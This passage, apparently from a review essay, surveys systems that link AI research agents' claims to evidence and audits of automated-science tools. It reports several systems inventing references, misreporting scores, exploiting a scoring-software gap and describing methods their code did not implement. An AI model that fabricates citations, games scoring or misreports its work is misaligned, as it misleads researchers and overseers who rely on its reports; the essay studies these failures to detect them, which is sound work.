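Now suppose a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of errors. The chance that a step leaves an error behind falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and

P(all ten correct) = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

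The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often have a common cause. If the only possible error were a misread unit that spoiled all ten steps, the chance of complete success would be 0.95 even without checks. The calculation also assumes that the check is equally good at every step. When the same model does the work and the checking, the misunderstanding that caused an error may also lead it to approve the result, and the 80% figure is then too high.

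False alarms also accumulate. At the rate measured for sonnet-4-6 in the DREAMS test, a run of ten correct results would have an 83% chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − (52/62)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83). For fable-5, the chance would be about 15%.

Recording lineage helps an agent repair errors. If a check at step 7 finds that an error began at step 3, the record shows which later results used the bad value and need redoing. Without it, the agent has to start again or guess which results are affected.

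These records do not guarantee that a number is correct. Cirfeta acknowledges that hashes detect changes to files but cannot prove that the program that made the files is scientifically right. When Chen and colleagues replayed 30 decisions whose inputs were all current, two were still wrong. The uncalibrated pKa calculation could also have matching hashes and a complete lineage and still be far from the measured value. The lineage would show that the agent never ran a calibration, but only a chemist or a rule that checks for calibration would detect the omission.

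## Linking claims to the evidence that can support them

Lineage shows which files and steps a result came from, but not whether the result supports the sentence an agent writes about it. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain. A log of every model call would contain both numbers without connecting them.

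One proposal is to store each claim as a separate record with a link to the evidence, the value taken from it and a checker's verdict, such as "supported", "contradicted" or "needs human review". A reviewer could then list every unsupported claim in a draft without reading the whole log. The format only records the verdict, so someone still has to decide what kind of evidence each claim needs.

### What each record can support

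The table applies this question to the inhibitor example. It adds a fifth kind of record, the replicated finding, which is a checked result that independent runs have confirmed.

| Record | What it can support | What it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved statement | "The authors reported inhibition" | "This compound inhibits the target under our conditions" |
| Plan step | "The next step is an assay at eight concentrations" | That anyone ran the assay, or how it turned out |
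| Tool output | "The instrument returned these readings" | "The compound lowered the protein's activity", because the control may have failed |
| Checked result | "The compound inhibited the protein in this run, and the control passed" | That another run would give the same result |
| Replicated finding | "The compound inhibits this protein under these conditions" | Effects on other proteins or in patients, or the absence of an error common to every run |

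A claim about the chemist's own conditions needs support from a completed test, however good the paper is. This rule limits only what the agent presents as established by its own work. Chemists can still rely on published results, since they cannot repeat them all. If several laboratories have reported inhibition of the human protein, the agent can say so and cite them, and the chemist may reasonably decide to skip the assay. How much such reports should raise confidence in the hypothesis is a separate calculation.

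### References that exist and references that support

Researchers at Google have turned a similar rule into a standard called Chain-of-Evidence. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes its two conditions. Completeness means that every claim has a recorded chain leading to evidence, and correctness means that the chain supports the claim. An agent that attached a random log line to every number would meet only the first condition.

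The full paper, *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), specifies the chain for four types of claim:

- A citation needs a work that exists and whose content matches the description of it.
- A number needs a recorded output, such as a line in an execution log.
- A description of a method needs the code that implements it.
- A conclusion needs supported numbers or methods, and reasoning from them that someone can verify.

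The researchers built a system, ScientistOne, to meet this standard. It collects references by querying a scholarly database and reads up to 100 full papers on a topic. Before the system writes the paper, a model drafts a summary that tags every factual claim with its source, such as a log line or a reference. Ordinary code checks that the source exists and that the main score matches the best run. Another model looks for exaggerated claims and missing comparisons. The system then writes the paper and checks the claims again, because rephrasing can change their meaning. A draft that still has a serious violation cannot become the final paper.

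Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five automated research systems. The systems all used Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on the same five computer-systems problems.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with code that broke task rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
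| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |

DeepScientist invented 21% of its references because it wrote them from the model's memory. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 both retrieve their references, and neither invented any. AI Scientist-v2 has no system comparable to ScientistOne's for linking claims to evidence, so retrieval alone is enough to explain the perfect score.

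Reproducing the scores also exposed a claim linked to the wrong evidence. In one AI Scientist-v2 run, the chosen program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. The logs contained the reported score, but it came from a different version of the program. A check that only looked for the number in the records would have passed it. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures had more mundane causes, such as missing helper files that made the submitted program crash.

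The rule-breaking column probably understates the problem. One ScientistOne program rearranged data columns, which exploited a gap in the scoring software, but only one of five model judges flagged it, so the paper was counted as having no violation. AI Scientist-v2's ten violations came mostly from a poor fit between its design and these tasks, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the other systems on rule-breaking or on how well methods matched code.

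The one ScientistOne paper that did not match its code described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model. The code used a fixed routing procedure and never called a model, but the paper still passed ScientistOne's own checks. Meng and Pfister's shorter account gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what competing systems wrongly described. Anyone who checked only that the cited paper exists would miss this discrepancy.

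The audit's reference check has the same limitation. It looks for each cited work in scholarly databases, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. ScientistOne does use a model to check whether the cited work supports the claim, but the model is given only the abstract and could miss details later in the paper, such as the use of a mouse protein.

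Numerical claims are easier to check. Software traced 627 of the 639 in ScientistOne's papers to a matching log line, and of the other 12, two to four were real mismatches. But the software accepted differences of up to 5%, so a logged accuracy of 87% could count as a match for a reported 90%.

The audit does not check conclusions, and Meng and colleagues list this as an open problem. An agent could therefore pass all four checks with real references, correct numbers and an accurate method, and still draw a conclusion that its experiment does not justify.

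### Keeping extracted facts provisional

Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is hard even when the claim is a single fact. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists who study materials with neutron beams at a US government laboratory. A language model extracts facts from papers into a fixed form, along with the passage each came from. Each link between facts is marked "proposed" until a person accepts or rejects it. Searches rank accepted links above proposed ones and push rejected ones down.

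In one study, scientists wanted to model magnetism in a compound of strontium, manganese and antimony. The assistant read two papers about a similar compound with calcium in place of strontium and proposed 43 facts. The scientists could use these facts to choose which magnetic interactions to include in their model, but the system never treated them as facts about the strontium compound. A paper on the mouse protein could likewise give the chemist a reason to test the human one.

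The caution proved necessary, since reviewers marked only 11 of the 43 facts correct. In a larger trial, the model extracted 492 facts from 33 papers, and two of the researchers reviewed 334 of them. The model had marked 268 of the reviewed facts "supported", with these results:

| Reviewers' verdict | Facts marked "supported" |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a sound citation | 186 (69%) |
| Correct value, defective citation | 27 (10%) |
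| Wrong field, too vague or unsupported by the passage | 55 (21%) |

The reviewers started with facts that had suspicious citations, so the overall error rate may be lower. Asking the same model again whether each passage supported its fact helped only a little. The model flagged 32 of 69 incorrect values and 30 of 224 correct ones.

Better instructions appear to have helped more. Jacobson and colleagues revised the prompt to require a short exact quotation for every fact, among other changes. A reviewer then judged 56 of 59 randomly chosen facts correct and soundly cited. This sample is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which was weighted towards suspicious cases.

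Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a paper, but a real quotation may still describe the wrong material. In this system, people have to judge whether it describes the right one. This checking is laborious, and 158 of the original 492 facts still had no final verdict.

### Requiring an experiment behind every claim

A claim about the agent's own research also needs a link to an executed experiment. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that will not write a paper until every claim it keeps has such a link. It stores the research as a graph with six types of node (problem, gap, hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim) and five permitted relations:

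| Relation | Connects | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies | Problem to gap | The gap in earlier work falls within the task |
| Motivates | Gap to hypothesis | The hypothesis addresses the gap and could turn out false |
| Tested by | Hypothesis to experiment | The experiment can distinguish the predicted outcome from one that would refute it |
| Produces | Experiment to finding | The finding agrees with the records of a valid run |
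| Supports | Finding to claim | The claim goes no further than the finding |

A valid chain for a claim must include this path:

hypothesis → experiment → finding → claim

In the inhibitor example, the paper could help identify a gap and motivate the hypothesis, but no relation leads directly from a gap to a claim. The assay plan could fill in part of the experiment node. Without readings there would be no finding, so no valid chain would support the claim that the compound inhibits the protein.

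A language model inspects the graph for weak nodes, which are nodes whose content fails the condition on one of their links. Repair then proceeds as follows:

1. The inspector traces the problem to the earliest weak node.
2. Software saves the graph and removes the later nodes whose content depends on the weak one.
3. Agents replace the weak node and rebuild the later ones in order, running new experiments where needed.
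4. The inspector examines the new graph, and software restores an earlier version if the repair made things worse.
5. The process repeats until every retained claim has a valid chain or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the system returns "Incomplete" and writes no paper.

In one run on text classification, the research gap was about needlessly complicated classifiers, but the hypothesis was about how a model distributes its attention. The experiment ran successfully, so a check that looked only at completion would have passed it. The inspector found that the hypothesis did not address the gap, and the agents redid everything from the hypothesis through the claim.

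The rule for undoing a repair compares the sets of weak nodes, W, and valid chains, V, before and after. The software rejects the new graph if

|W(new)| > |W(old)| or V(old) ⊄ V(new)

The second condition is met when at least one previously valid chain is missing from the new graph. Rejecting repairs that meet it protects sound work from bad repairs, but would also block a repair that correctly removed a mistaken chain.

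The graph also lacks a relation for a finding that contradicts a claim. The inspector has instructions to keep negative results, but a claim needs only one valid chain. If the compound inhibited the protein in one run but not in two others, the successful run could still provide that chain. The inspector might object, but no fixed rule requires the claim to mention the negative results. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often collect evidence and then ignore it, so the missing relation could matter in practice.

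### Why most claims still failed an outside check

Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research systems on 45 tasks, using the same language model throughout. They measured claim support as

claim support rate = supported claims ÷ all claims extracted from the finished papers

and data consistency as the share of reported experimental values that matched the run's records.

| System | Claim support | Data consistency |
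|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |

EviGraph had the highest rate of claim support, but about 62% of the claims in its papers failed the outside check even though they had passed the internal release gate.

Part of the explanation is that the two checks cover different claims. The gate examines the claim nodes in the graph. The outside measure covers every substantive statement in the paper, including those about earlier research, the importance of the problem and the novelty of the method. Yet the judge accepts only evidence that the run produced. A correct, properly cited statement about earlier research therefore counts as unsupported, so even a flawless paper would probably score well below 100%.

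The measure is also strict. It splits compound sentences, counts repeated claims separately and rejects a claim if any essential part is ambiguous. But some of the failures may be real overstatements. The inspector, a language model, can approve a weak link between a claim and its evidence, and the model that writes the paper can broaden a claim.

The overall figure does not distinguish between these explanations. A separate rate for claims about experiments would be much more informative, and it could be calculated because the software that extracted the claims also labelled their types.

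The data consistency figure is a clearer sign of a problem, because every reported value should match a record of the run. About one in eight did not, even though the release rules require a traceable source for each value. Some of these mismatches may have occurred because the paper left out details needed to identify the right record. Others may cite a real file that contains a different number.

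It is also unclear whether EviGraph improved claim support through the rule that blocks writing, the repairs, or the small pilot experiments that discard weak hypotheses at the start. Ren and colleagues did no ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time, because they considered the components too tightly connected for the results to be interpretable. That is a reasonable concern about removing the graph itself, but they could still have switched off only the blocking rule and checked the resulting papers in the same way.

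Such a test would need an independent measure. *VeriLoop* (2026) warns that comparing a gate that blocks violations with one that lets them through is circular if it only counts how many of those violations get past. The outside check on EviGraph avoids this problem because it ignores the graph's own "supports" labels and requires records of the experiment.

### Writing down what would disprove a claim

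Model judges are a weak substitute for explicit tests. *VeriLoop* cites an audit of AI-generated papers in which 21.2% of claims were fabricated and AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabrications. A claim is easier to check when whoever makes it has already specified what result would disprove it.

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose publishing research as a package of files that agents can use. The package has four parts: the scientific reasoning, the code, a history that includes failed attempts, and the raw evidence. Each claim has its own entry, which for the inhibitor might look like this invented example:

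| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The compound inhibits the human protein |
| Conditions | Purified protein, up to 100 micromoles per litre |
| Falsification criteria | In a run whose control passed, activity at the highest concentration stays above 80% of its untreated level |
| Status | Untested |
| Proof | None; assay planned |

The package also labels material as human input, a model's suggestion or executed work, which makes it harder to mistake a planned assay for a finished one. Agents correctly answered 93.7% of questions about a piece of research when they had these packages, compared with 72.4% when they had the original paper and code. Liu and colleagues also report that successful reproductions rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. These results show that the packages are easier to use, but provide little evidence about whether the claims in them are true.

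Software cannot run a falsification criterion written in ordinary prose. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, present ARATest, which adds a precise declaration of the cases a claim covers, the quantities to compare and the comparison that must hold. For a claim that should hold in every case, the verdict follows three rules:

- The claim is violated if any case fails.
- It is inconclusive if no case fails but at least one cannot be decided.
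- It holds if every case passes.

The declaration prevents the test from using irrelevant cases. One paper claims that a measure of how serious an image classifier's mistakes are can predict its performance on unfamiliar images better than ordinary accuracy can. The claim covers four datasets and excludes a fifth. On one of the four, the new measure's correlation with performance is 0.903, compared with 0.275 for ordinary accuracy. On the excluded dataset, the new measure's correlation is only 0.582, compared with 0.980 for ordinary accuracy. A test that included the fifth dataset would wrongly reject the claim.

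He and colleagues applied ARATest to 243 claims from 33 packages. Only 54 had a faithful declaration that the software could connect to evidence. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Two violations revealed errors in published papers, where the text contradicted the papers' own tables. Both papers' authors confirmed the mistakes.

ARATest also found all 553 errors that the researchers had planted in reported tables, with no false alarms on 19 correct ones. Two language-model judges given the same evidence found 342 and 319 of the errors. These results strongly support using code wherever a claim is precise enough. But the researchers designed the types of test around these same claims, and ARATest could not test most of them. When ARATest tests a claim against reported evidence, "holds" means only that the claim agrees with the recorded results. If the control in the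 inhibitor assay had failed and the table contained bad readings, the result for a claim that matched the table would still be "holds".

### Linking during the work or afterwards

ScientistOne and EviGraph link claims to evidence before or during writing, while the system still has access to its code and logs. However, a model that misinterpreted an experiment may also choose the evidence for claims about it. A different model can examine the work and reconstruct the links afterwards, but it has to infer which evidence the agent used.

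Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) take the second approach in *LEDGER*. Their software copies the records of an ordinary agent session while the session runs. Code organises the messages, tool calls and results, then a separate model groups them into steps and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the original records.

In one session, an agent added a function to a software library, and its tests passed. It then noticed that it had not handled missing inputs properly, fixed the problem and ran another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing run. The reconstructed graph showed which test covered the main function and which covered the later fix, so a reviewer could tell how much of the work the agent's claim of success applied to.

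Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records available. They demonstrate the system on two sessions but do not measure how accurate the links are. ARATest's results suggest that reconstruction can introduce errors, because four of its eight violations came from converting papers into packages. He and colleagues also traced one inconsistency to a conversion that had swapped two column headings, although the published claim was correct.

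The best evidence on what record-keeping contributes comes from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its system, Xcientist, saves source passages, design changes and test requirements as the research proceeds. The researchers then audited its claims and those of three other systems by asking three questions:

- Does the cited source support the idea attributed to it?
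- Is the method in the claim the one that the agent actually ran?
- Do the experiments support the conclusion?

Agents change their methods as they work, so a result may not test the original claim. In a traffic-forecasting project, Xcientist was supposed to add a correction to an existing model. Its first version replaced the model instead and performed worse. Even a good result from that version would not have shown that the correction worked.

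Wang and colleagues distinguish a confirmed mismatch from a claim that the auditor cannot verify because records are missing. Their main measure combines the two:

claim drift rate = (mismatched + unverifiable claims) ÷ all claims audited

Xcientist had a lower rate than every other system in all nine comparisons across three research projects. But adding up the counts from the three projects shows an important difference that the combined rate hides. The last two columns include the results of a second review, in which a newer model with web access searched for evidence on the claims that were unverifiable at first.

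| System | Checks | Mismatched at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatched after wider search | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) | 7 (5.7%) |

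At first, confirmed mismatches were about as rare for EvoScientist as for Xcientist, but auditors could not verify half of EvoScientist's claims. The wider search found support for most of the unverifiable claims from the three other systems, but it also found 34 more mismatches. Incomplete records had therefore made some sound claims look doubtful and hidden some real errors.

These judgements are uncertain. When people reviewed 20 selected records, they kept the automated label for 14. Five of the other six changed from unverifiable to supported after the reviewers found records of the runs that the automated audit had not used. Each system also made different claims, so the lower mismatch rate may partly reflect more cautious claims. The researchers did not test Xcientist's graph, design records and test requirements separately.

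Good records can still help an agent or reader limit a claim to what the experiments support. In another project, Xcientist developed a memory system for language-model agents, which raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% fewer tokens. Xcientist did not test the effect of removing some components, so the records support the claim that the complete system improved on the earlier one, but not claims about which components caused the improvement.

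## When a hypothesis may be accepted, and how it is withdrawn

A link from a claim to its evidence records why an agent believes the claim, but doesn't determine how much evidence the agent needs before building on it, or what to do with the later work if the evidence turns out to be bad. An agent that accepts "the compound inhibits the protein" may then search for the mechanism, design follow-up assays and draft a report. If the control later fails, the agent has to discard some of that work but can keep the rest.

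### Keeping the reasons for a belief

AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described the truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with its justifications, each of which lists the premises it rests on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications has all its premises in, and "out" otherwise. When a premise fails, the program relabels everything that depended on it.

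Suppose the chemist has run the assay twice. The belief that the compound inhibits the protein then has two justifications:

- Run 1 showed inhibition, its control passed, and the batch of compound was pure.
- Run 2 showed inhibition, its control passed, and the batch of compound was pure.

If the control in run 1 was mislabelled, the first justification fails, but the second still supports the belief. If the batch was contaminated, both justifications fail, and the belief is withdrawn along with any conclusions that rested only on it. Under execution lineage, by contrast, a file becomes stale when any of its inputs changes.

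*AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to a research agent. Each claim has one or more sets of evidence that would be enough to support it, and when a piece of evidence is rejected, the system relabels the claims that relied on it. Unlike the classical programs, it has no justifications that hold only while something is absent, such as "nobody has reported contamination". Purity would therefore have to be an explicit premise, and someone would have to remember to withdraw it if contamination were reported.

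Agents usually store their memories in ordinary language, so a model has to work out which memories a new fact undermines. *PACMI* treats this as truth maintenance and keeps withdrawn records so that the agent can still answer questions about what it believed at the time. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that storing the reasons for each verdict was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls in its main test, though it protects only against changes to reasons the agent recorded.

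*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten open-weight models could do this bookkeeping from the conversation alone. The models had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again, but B was still the right choice because it had the highest score.

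The models had all answered the first question correctly, but when the answer should have stayed the same after the withdrawal, as in this case, they kept it only 46.7% of the time. When the answer should have changed, they were right 93.1% of the time. They tended to discard the conclusion along with one of its reasons, and some seemed to treat the candidate as disqualified.

Letting the models write a short explanation raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks. The bias was reversed on one task, which involved tracking changing facts. These were fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better, but ordinary code can apply the rule perfectly once the reasons are recorded.

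Truth maintenance requires little to accept a belief. If the inhibitor agent records the abstract as sufficient justification for a belief, the system accepts that belief until someone withdraws the abstract.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, set a numerical bar. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives an agent a registry of hypotheses and a set of tools for changing it. A hypothesis goes through these steps:

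1. The agent proposes it, along with a result that would test it and a starting belief P(H), the probability the agent assigns to its being true.
2. The agent runs a test and attaches the result as supporting, refuting or inconclusive evidence.
3. The agent certifies that the setup was adequate and the result valid. Without this certificate, the registry keeps the evidence but leaves P(H) unchanged.
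4. The agent states a new P(H) and explains the change.
5. The agent can mark the hypothesis "supported" if P(H) is at least 0.8, or "refuted" if it is at most 0.2. The software rejects a verdict that does not meet the threshold. A hypothesis that the agent cannot test further becomes "dormant".

The agent can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if each original hypothesis already has a verdict or some evidence. This keeps it from building one guess on another.

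Agents investigated which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces prefers for three families of compounds, and why. In one family, the agent gave a textbook explanation a starting belief of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after testing. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent's belief in another idea rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and that idea became part of the final rule. The agents checked their final rules by predicting the structures of compounds they had not yet examined, which is better evidence for the rules than the agents' beliefs.

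The software enforces the thresholds, but the agent supplies the beliefs and certifies its own evidence, so it could state a belief of 0.8 after a weak test. Literature also counts as evidence, and Takahara and Mizoguchi describe the certificate only for computations and analyses. As described, the rules might let the inhibitor agent attach the abstract, state a belief of 0.85 and mark the hypothesis supported without an assay.

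The strength of evidence needed to reach 0.8 also depends on the starting belief. Under Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the odds are P(H) / (1 − P(H)), and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Going from 0.35 to 0.8 takes a ratio of 7.4, but going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes only 1.7. The agents did not use this formula, but it shows how easily a confident start can lead to acceptance.

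Starting beliefs averaged 0.35 for entirely new hypotheses, 0.70 for refinements and 0.81 for mergers, so a typical merged hypothesis began above the threshold. Evidence for the hypotheses it combines may justify some confidence, but if it asserts everything they do, it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them.

Every hypothesis with a starting belief above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high starting beliefs only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested its favourites severely enough. Having someone else design tests for the favourites would help distinguish these explanations.

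### The comparison with a planning agent

The researchers tested whether the protocol changed behaviour by comparing an agent that followed it with one that makes a plan, carries it out and revises it. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools, and each was run three times. Tests made up 83% of the planning agent's classified steps, and none of its steps were classified as belief updates. With the protocol, 78% of transitions from a piece of evidence went directly to a belief update.

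The planning agent's count of zero belief updates is less informative than it looks, because that agent had no tool for recording beliefs. For the agent with the protocol, software counted an update whenever attached evidence changed P(H). The planning agent's updates counted only if it wrote about its belief in free text and GPT-5.5 labeled the text as an update. It may have revised its beliefs without writing about them. The agent with the protocol also had instructions on how to handle hypotheses.

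The comparison therefore shows that an agent with a belief tool will use it, but not that the planning agent kept refuted ideas or reached worse answers. A fairer comparison would have both agents state their beliefs after each test and then score their final explanations.

The models also used the protocol differently. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled them all. GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left 36% of them open. GPT-4.1 proposed 4.0, and in one run it ran computations but never attached the results to its three hypotheses.

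Even then, the agent could move on to its final report. A run ends after three rounds without a tool call, and the software then asks for a report. The rules control when a hypothesis is labelled "supported", but the agent can report without that label. The protocol also treats "supported" as final, and the researchers describe no procedure for withdrawing faulty evidence and relabelling the hypotheses based on it.

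### Predicting how hard a mistake would be to undo

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) covers both acceptance and withdrawal. The system, DeepRewind, controls an existing web-research agent called Open Deep Research. DeepRewind stores the state of the research as a graph whose nodes are sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and draft passages. Edges record relations such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on".

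Before the agent commits to a claim, a language model predicts how doing so would change the graph. This model can refer to sources and evidence but cannot create or alter them, so it cannot invent support for the claim. The prediction gives three numbers between 0 and 1, shown here with invented values for the inhibitor example.

| Component | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | How much the commitment reduces uncertainty among rival hypotheses, as a share of the maximum | 0.6 |
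| Information loss | The share of the weighted evidence that contradicts the claim | 0.3 |
| Recovery cost | The work to redo if the claim fails, at 0.15 for each later item that depends on it | 0.6 (four items) |

Their average is the irreversibility, here (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5. The system also estimates trigger coverage, the chance that later research steps would expose a contradiction. It allows the commitment if

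irreversibility × (1 − trigger coverage) ≤ 0.35

If the plan still includes an assay, coverage might be 0.5. The risk is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the agent may commit. If the plan goes straight to the report, coverage might be only 0.2. The risk is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40, and the software blocks the commitment. The agent can then gather more evidence or reword the claim. A separate rule blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief near 0.5.

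The threshold rule estimates how hard a mistake would be to undo, but it sets no minimum for supporting evidence. If the agent has only the abstract, nothing contradicts the claim, so the information loss is 0. Even with the other two components at their maximum of 1, the irreversibility is only 0.67. At the default coverage of 0.5, the risk is 0.33, and the rule allows the commitment. Abaskohi and colleagues found a similar problem in failed runs, where reliable but incomplete evidence could make the information loss look low, and the agent then committed before exploring the alternatives.

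After a commitment, the software watches for strong contradicting evidence. It calculates the belief in a claim as

belief = σ(β₀ + support − contradiction)

where σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, β₀ is a starting value, and each piece of evidence adds its strength times the reliability of its source. If strong, reliable evidence contradicts the claim and the belief falls below 0.5, the software retracts the commitment and marks dependent plans and drafts as stale. As in truth maintenance, findings with independent support stay.

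Suppose β₀ is 0, the abstract contributes 0.56 of support, and a failed attempt to show inhibition contributes 0.86 of contradiction. The belief is then σ(−0.30) ≈ 0.43, and the software retracts the claim. If the agent had also found a review article repeating the abstract and counted it as another 0.56 of support, the belief would be σ(0.26) ≈ 0.56, and the software would keep the claim. The formula does not correct for sources that repeat one another, so the graph must identify them.

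### Results with DeepRewind

Abaskohi and colleagues define a premature commitment as one that evidence found later in the same run invalidates. The measure is

premature-commitment rate = invalidated commitments ÷ accepted commitments

The tests ran GPT-4o on two sets of 100 research tasks, with three runs per setting. They also varied the agent's initial belief, which was either a single proposition drawn from the question or a model's ranking of five possible answers.

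| Starting belief | Open Deep Research | With DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|
| Single proposition | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| Most plausible of five | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| Least plausible of five | 46.4% | 20.2% |

A poor starting belief made premature commitments more common with or without DeepRewind, but DeepRewind cut their rate by more than half in each case.

In another test, the researchers planted evidence before the agent began its search and checked whether it adopted the planted position without independent support. When the evidence supported the starting proposition, the ordinary agent avoided doing so in 43.8% of runs, compared with 72.4% with DeepRewind. When the evidence contradicted the proposition, the figures were 38.2% and 76.0%. For a planted distraction, they were 61.2% and 83.4%.

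Across four models and both sets of tasks, DeepRewind also raised the share of expected findings that appeared in the final reports by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the share of reported findings that matched the reference answers by 3.1 points. It increased input tokens by 6.5%, output tokens by 4.2% and running time by 14%.

The choice of model mattered more than DeepRewind for finding the expected answers. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o found 16.2% of them without DeepRewind and 19.6% with it, while GPT-5.4 found 36.5% without it.

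The researchers also switched off parts of the system, which gives unusually direct evidence on whether recording the research state is enough.

| Version | Premature commitments | Expected findings reported, first task set |
|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Graph only | 31.5% | 16.3% |
| Graph and risk predictions, no blocking | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| Withdrawal only, no blocking | 31.2% | 17.8% |
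| Blocking, no withdrawal | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Full system | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Keeping a graph and writing down the risks made almost no difference until software acted on them. The records by themselves did not change the agent's decisions. No person reviewed them during the run, so the experiment does not test whether a reader of the graph would have caught the mistakes.

Withdrawal could hardly lower the premature-commitment rate, because the rate counts an invalidated commitment even if the software later retracts it. But withdrawal alone produced nearly half of the full system's improvement in the reports.

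### Blocking more or judging better

The fall from 31.7% to 13.1% could reflect good judgement about which commitments are risky or a general reluctance to commit. Blocking commitments at random would remove sound and unsound ones in equal proportion, so the rate should stay about the same. The large fall therefore suggests that the gate was somewhat selective, but it doesn't show how many sound commitments were blocked.

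Suppose an agent proposes 100 commitments, of which later evidence would invalidate 32. Both of these invented gates would bring the rate to about 13%:

| | Accepted | Invalidated later | Sound commitments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gate | 60 | 8 | 16 |
| Very strict gate | 23 | 3 | 48 |

Abaskohi and colleagues list the share of blocked commitments among their measures but give no figure for it. The reports improved, which is some evidence that the gate did not mostly discard good work, although an agent can research a blocked claim further and still include it in the report.

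Committing near the end of a run could also lower the rate without better judgement, because it leaves less time for contradicting evidence to appear. An agent that stops searching after the first supportive paper would have a low rate for the same reason, even if the paper was wrong. The rate therefore detects premature conclusions only when the agent keeps searching after it commits.

A stronger test would compare DeepRewind with a gate that blocks the same number of commitments at random and delays them by the same amount. It would also have people check the accepted claims against evidence from outside the run. The reported improvement comes from the best of only a few settings tried, so it may be smaller on new tasks.

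### Whether tracking beliefs leads to better discoveries

An agent that makes fewer mistaken commitments does not necessarily make more discoveries. Two other systems test discovery more directly, because their agents experiment in simulated worlds whose hidden laws the researchers know. Both systems write hypotheses as models that can produce predictions.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, which keeps a tree of hypotheses and compares each one's predictions with every experiment so far. It labels each experiment as supporting, conflicting or neutral, and the agent then divides its belief among the rival hypotheses. EpiCompass calculates how well a result fits a hypothesis, whereas the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol leaves that judgement to the agent.

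The tree also lists results that no hypothesis explains and experimental conditions the agent has not varied. To propose a hypothesis, the agent generates four candidates and chooses one based on how well it fits the evidence and what new direction it opens. When the agent first submits an answer, the software returns it once with the whole tree. The agent may then revise the answer, run more experiments or submit it unchanged. This review is compulsory, but the agent does not have to reach any particular level of belief before submitting.

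With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, EpiCompass correctly identified 60.9% of altered physical laws, compared with 46.6% for an ordinary free loop. On these tasks, the share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but did not revise its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Claims unsupported by the agent's own data fell from 25.1% to 19.8%.

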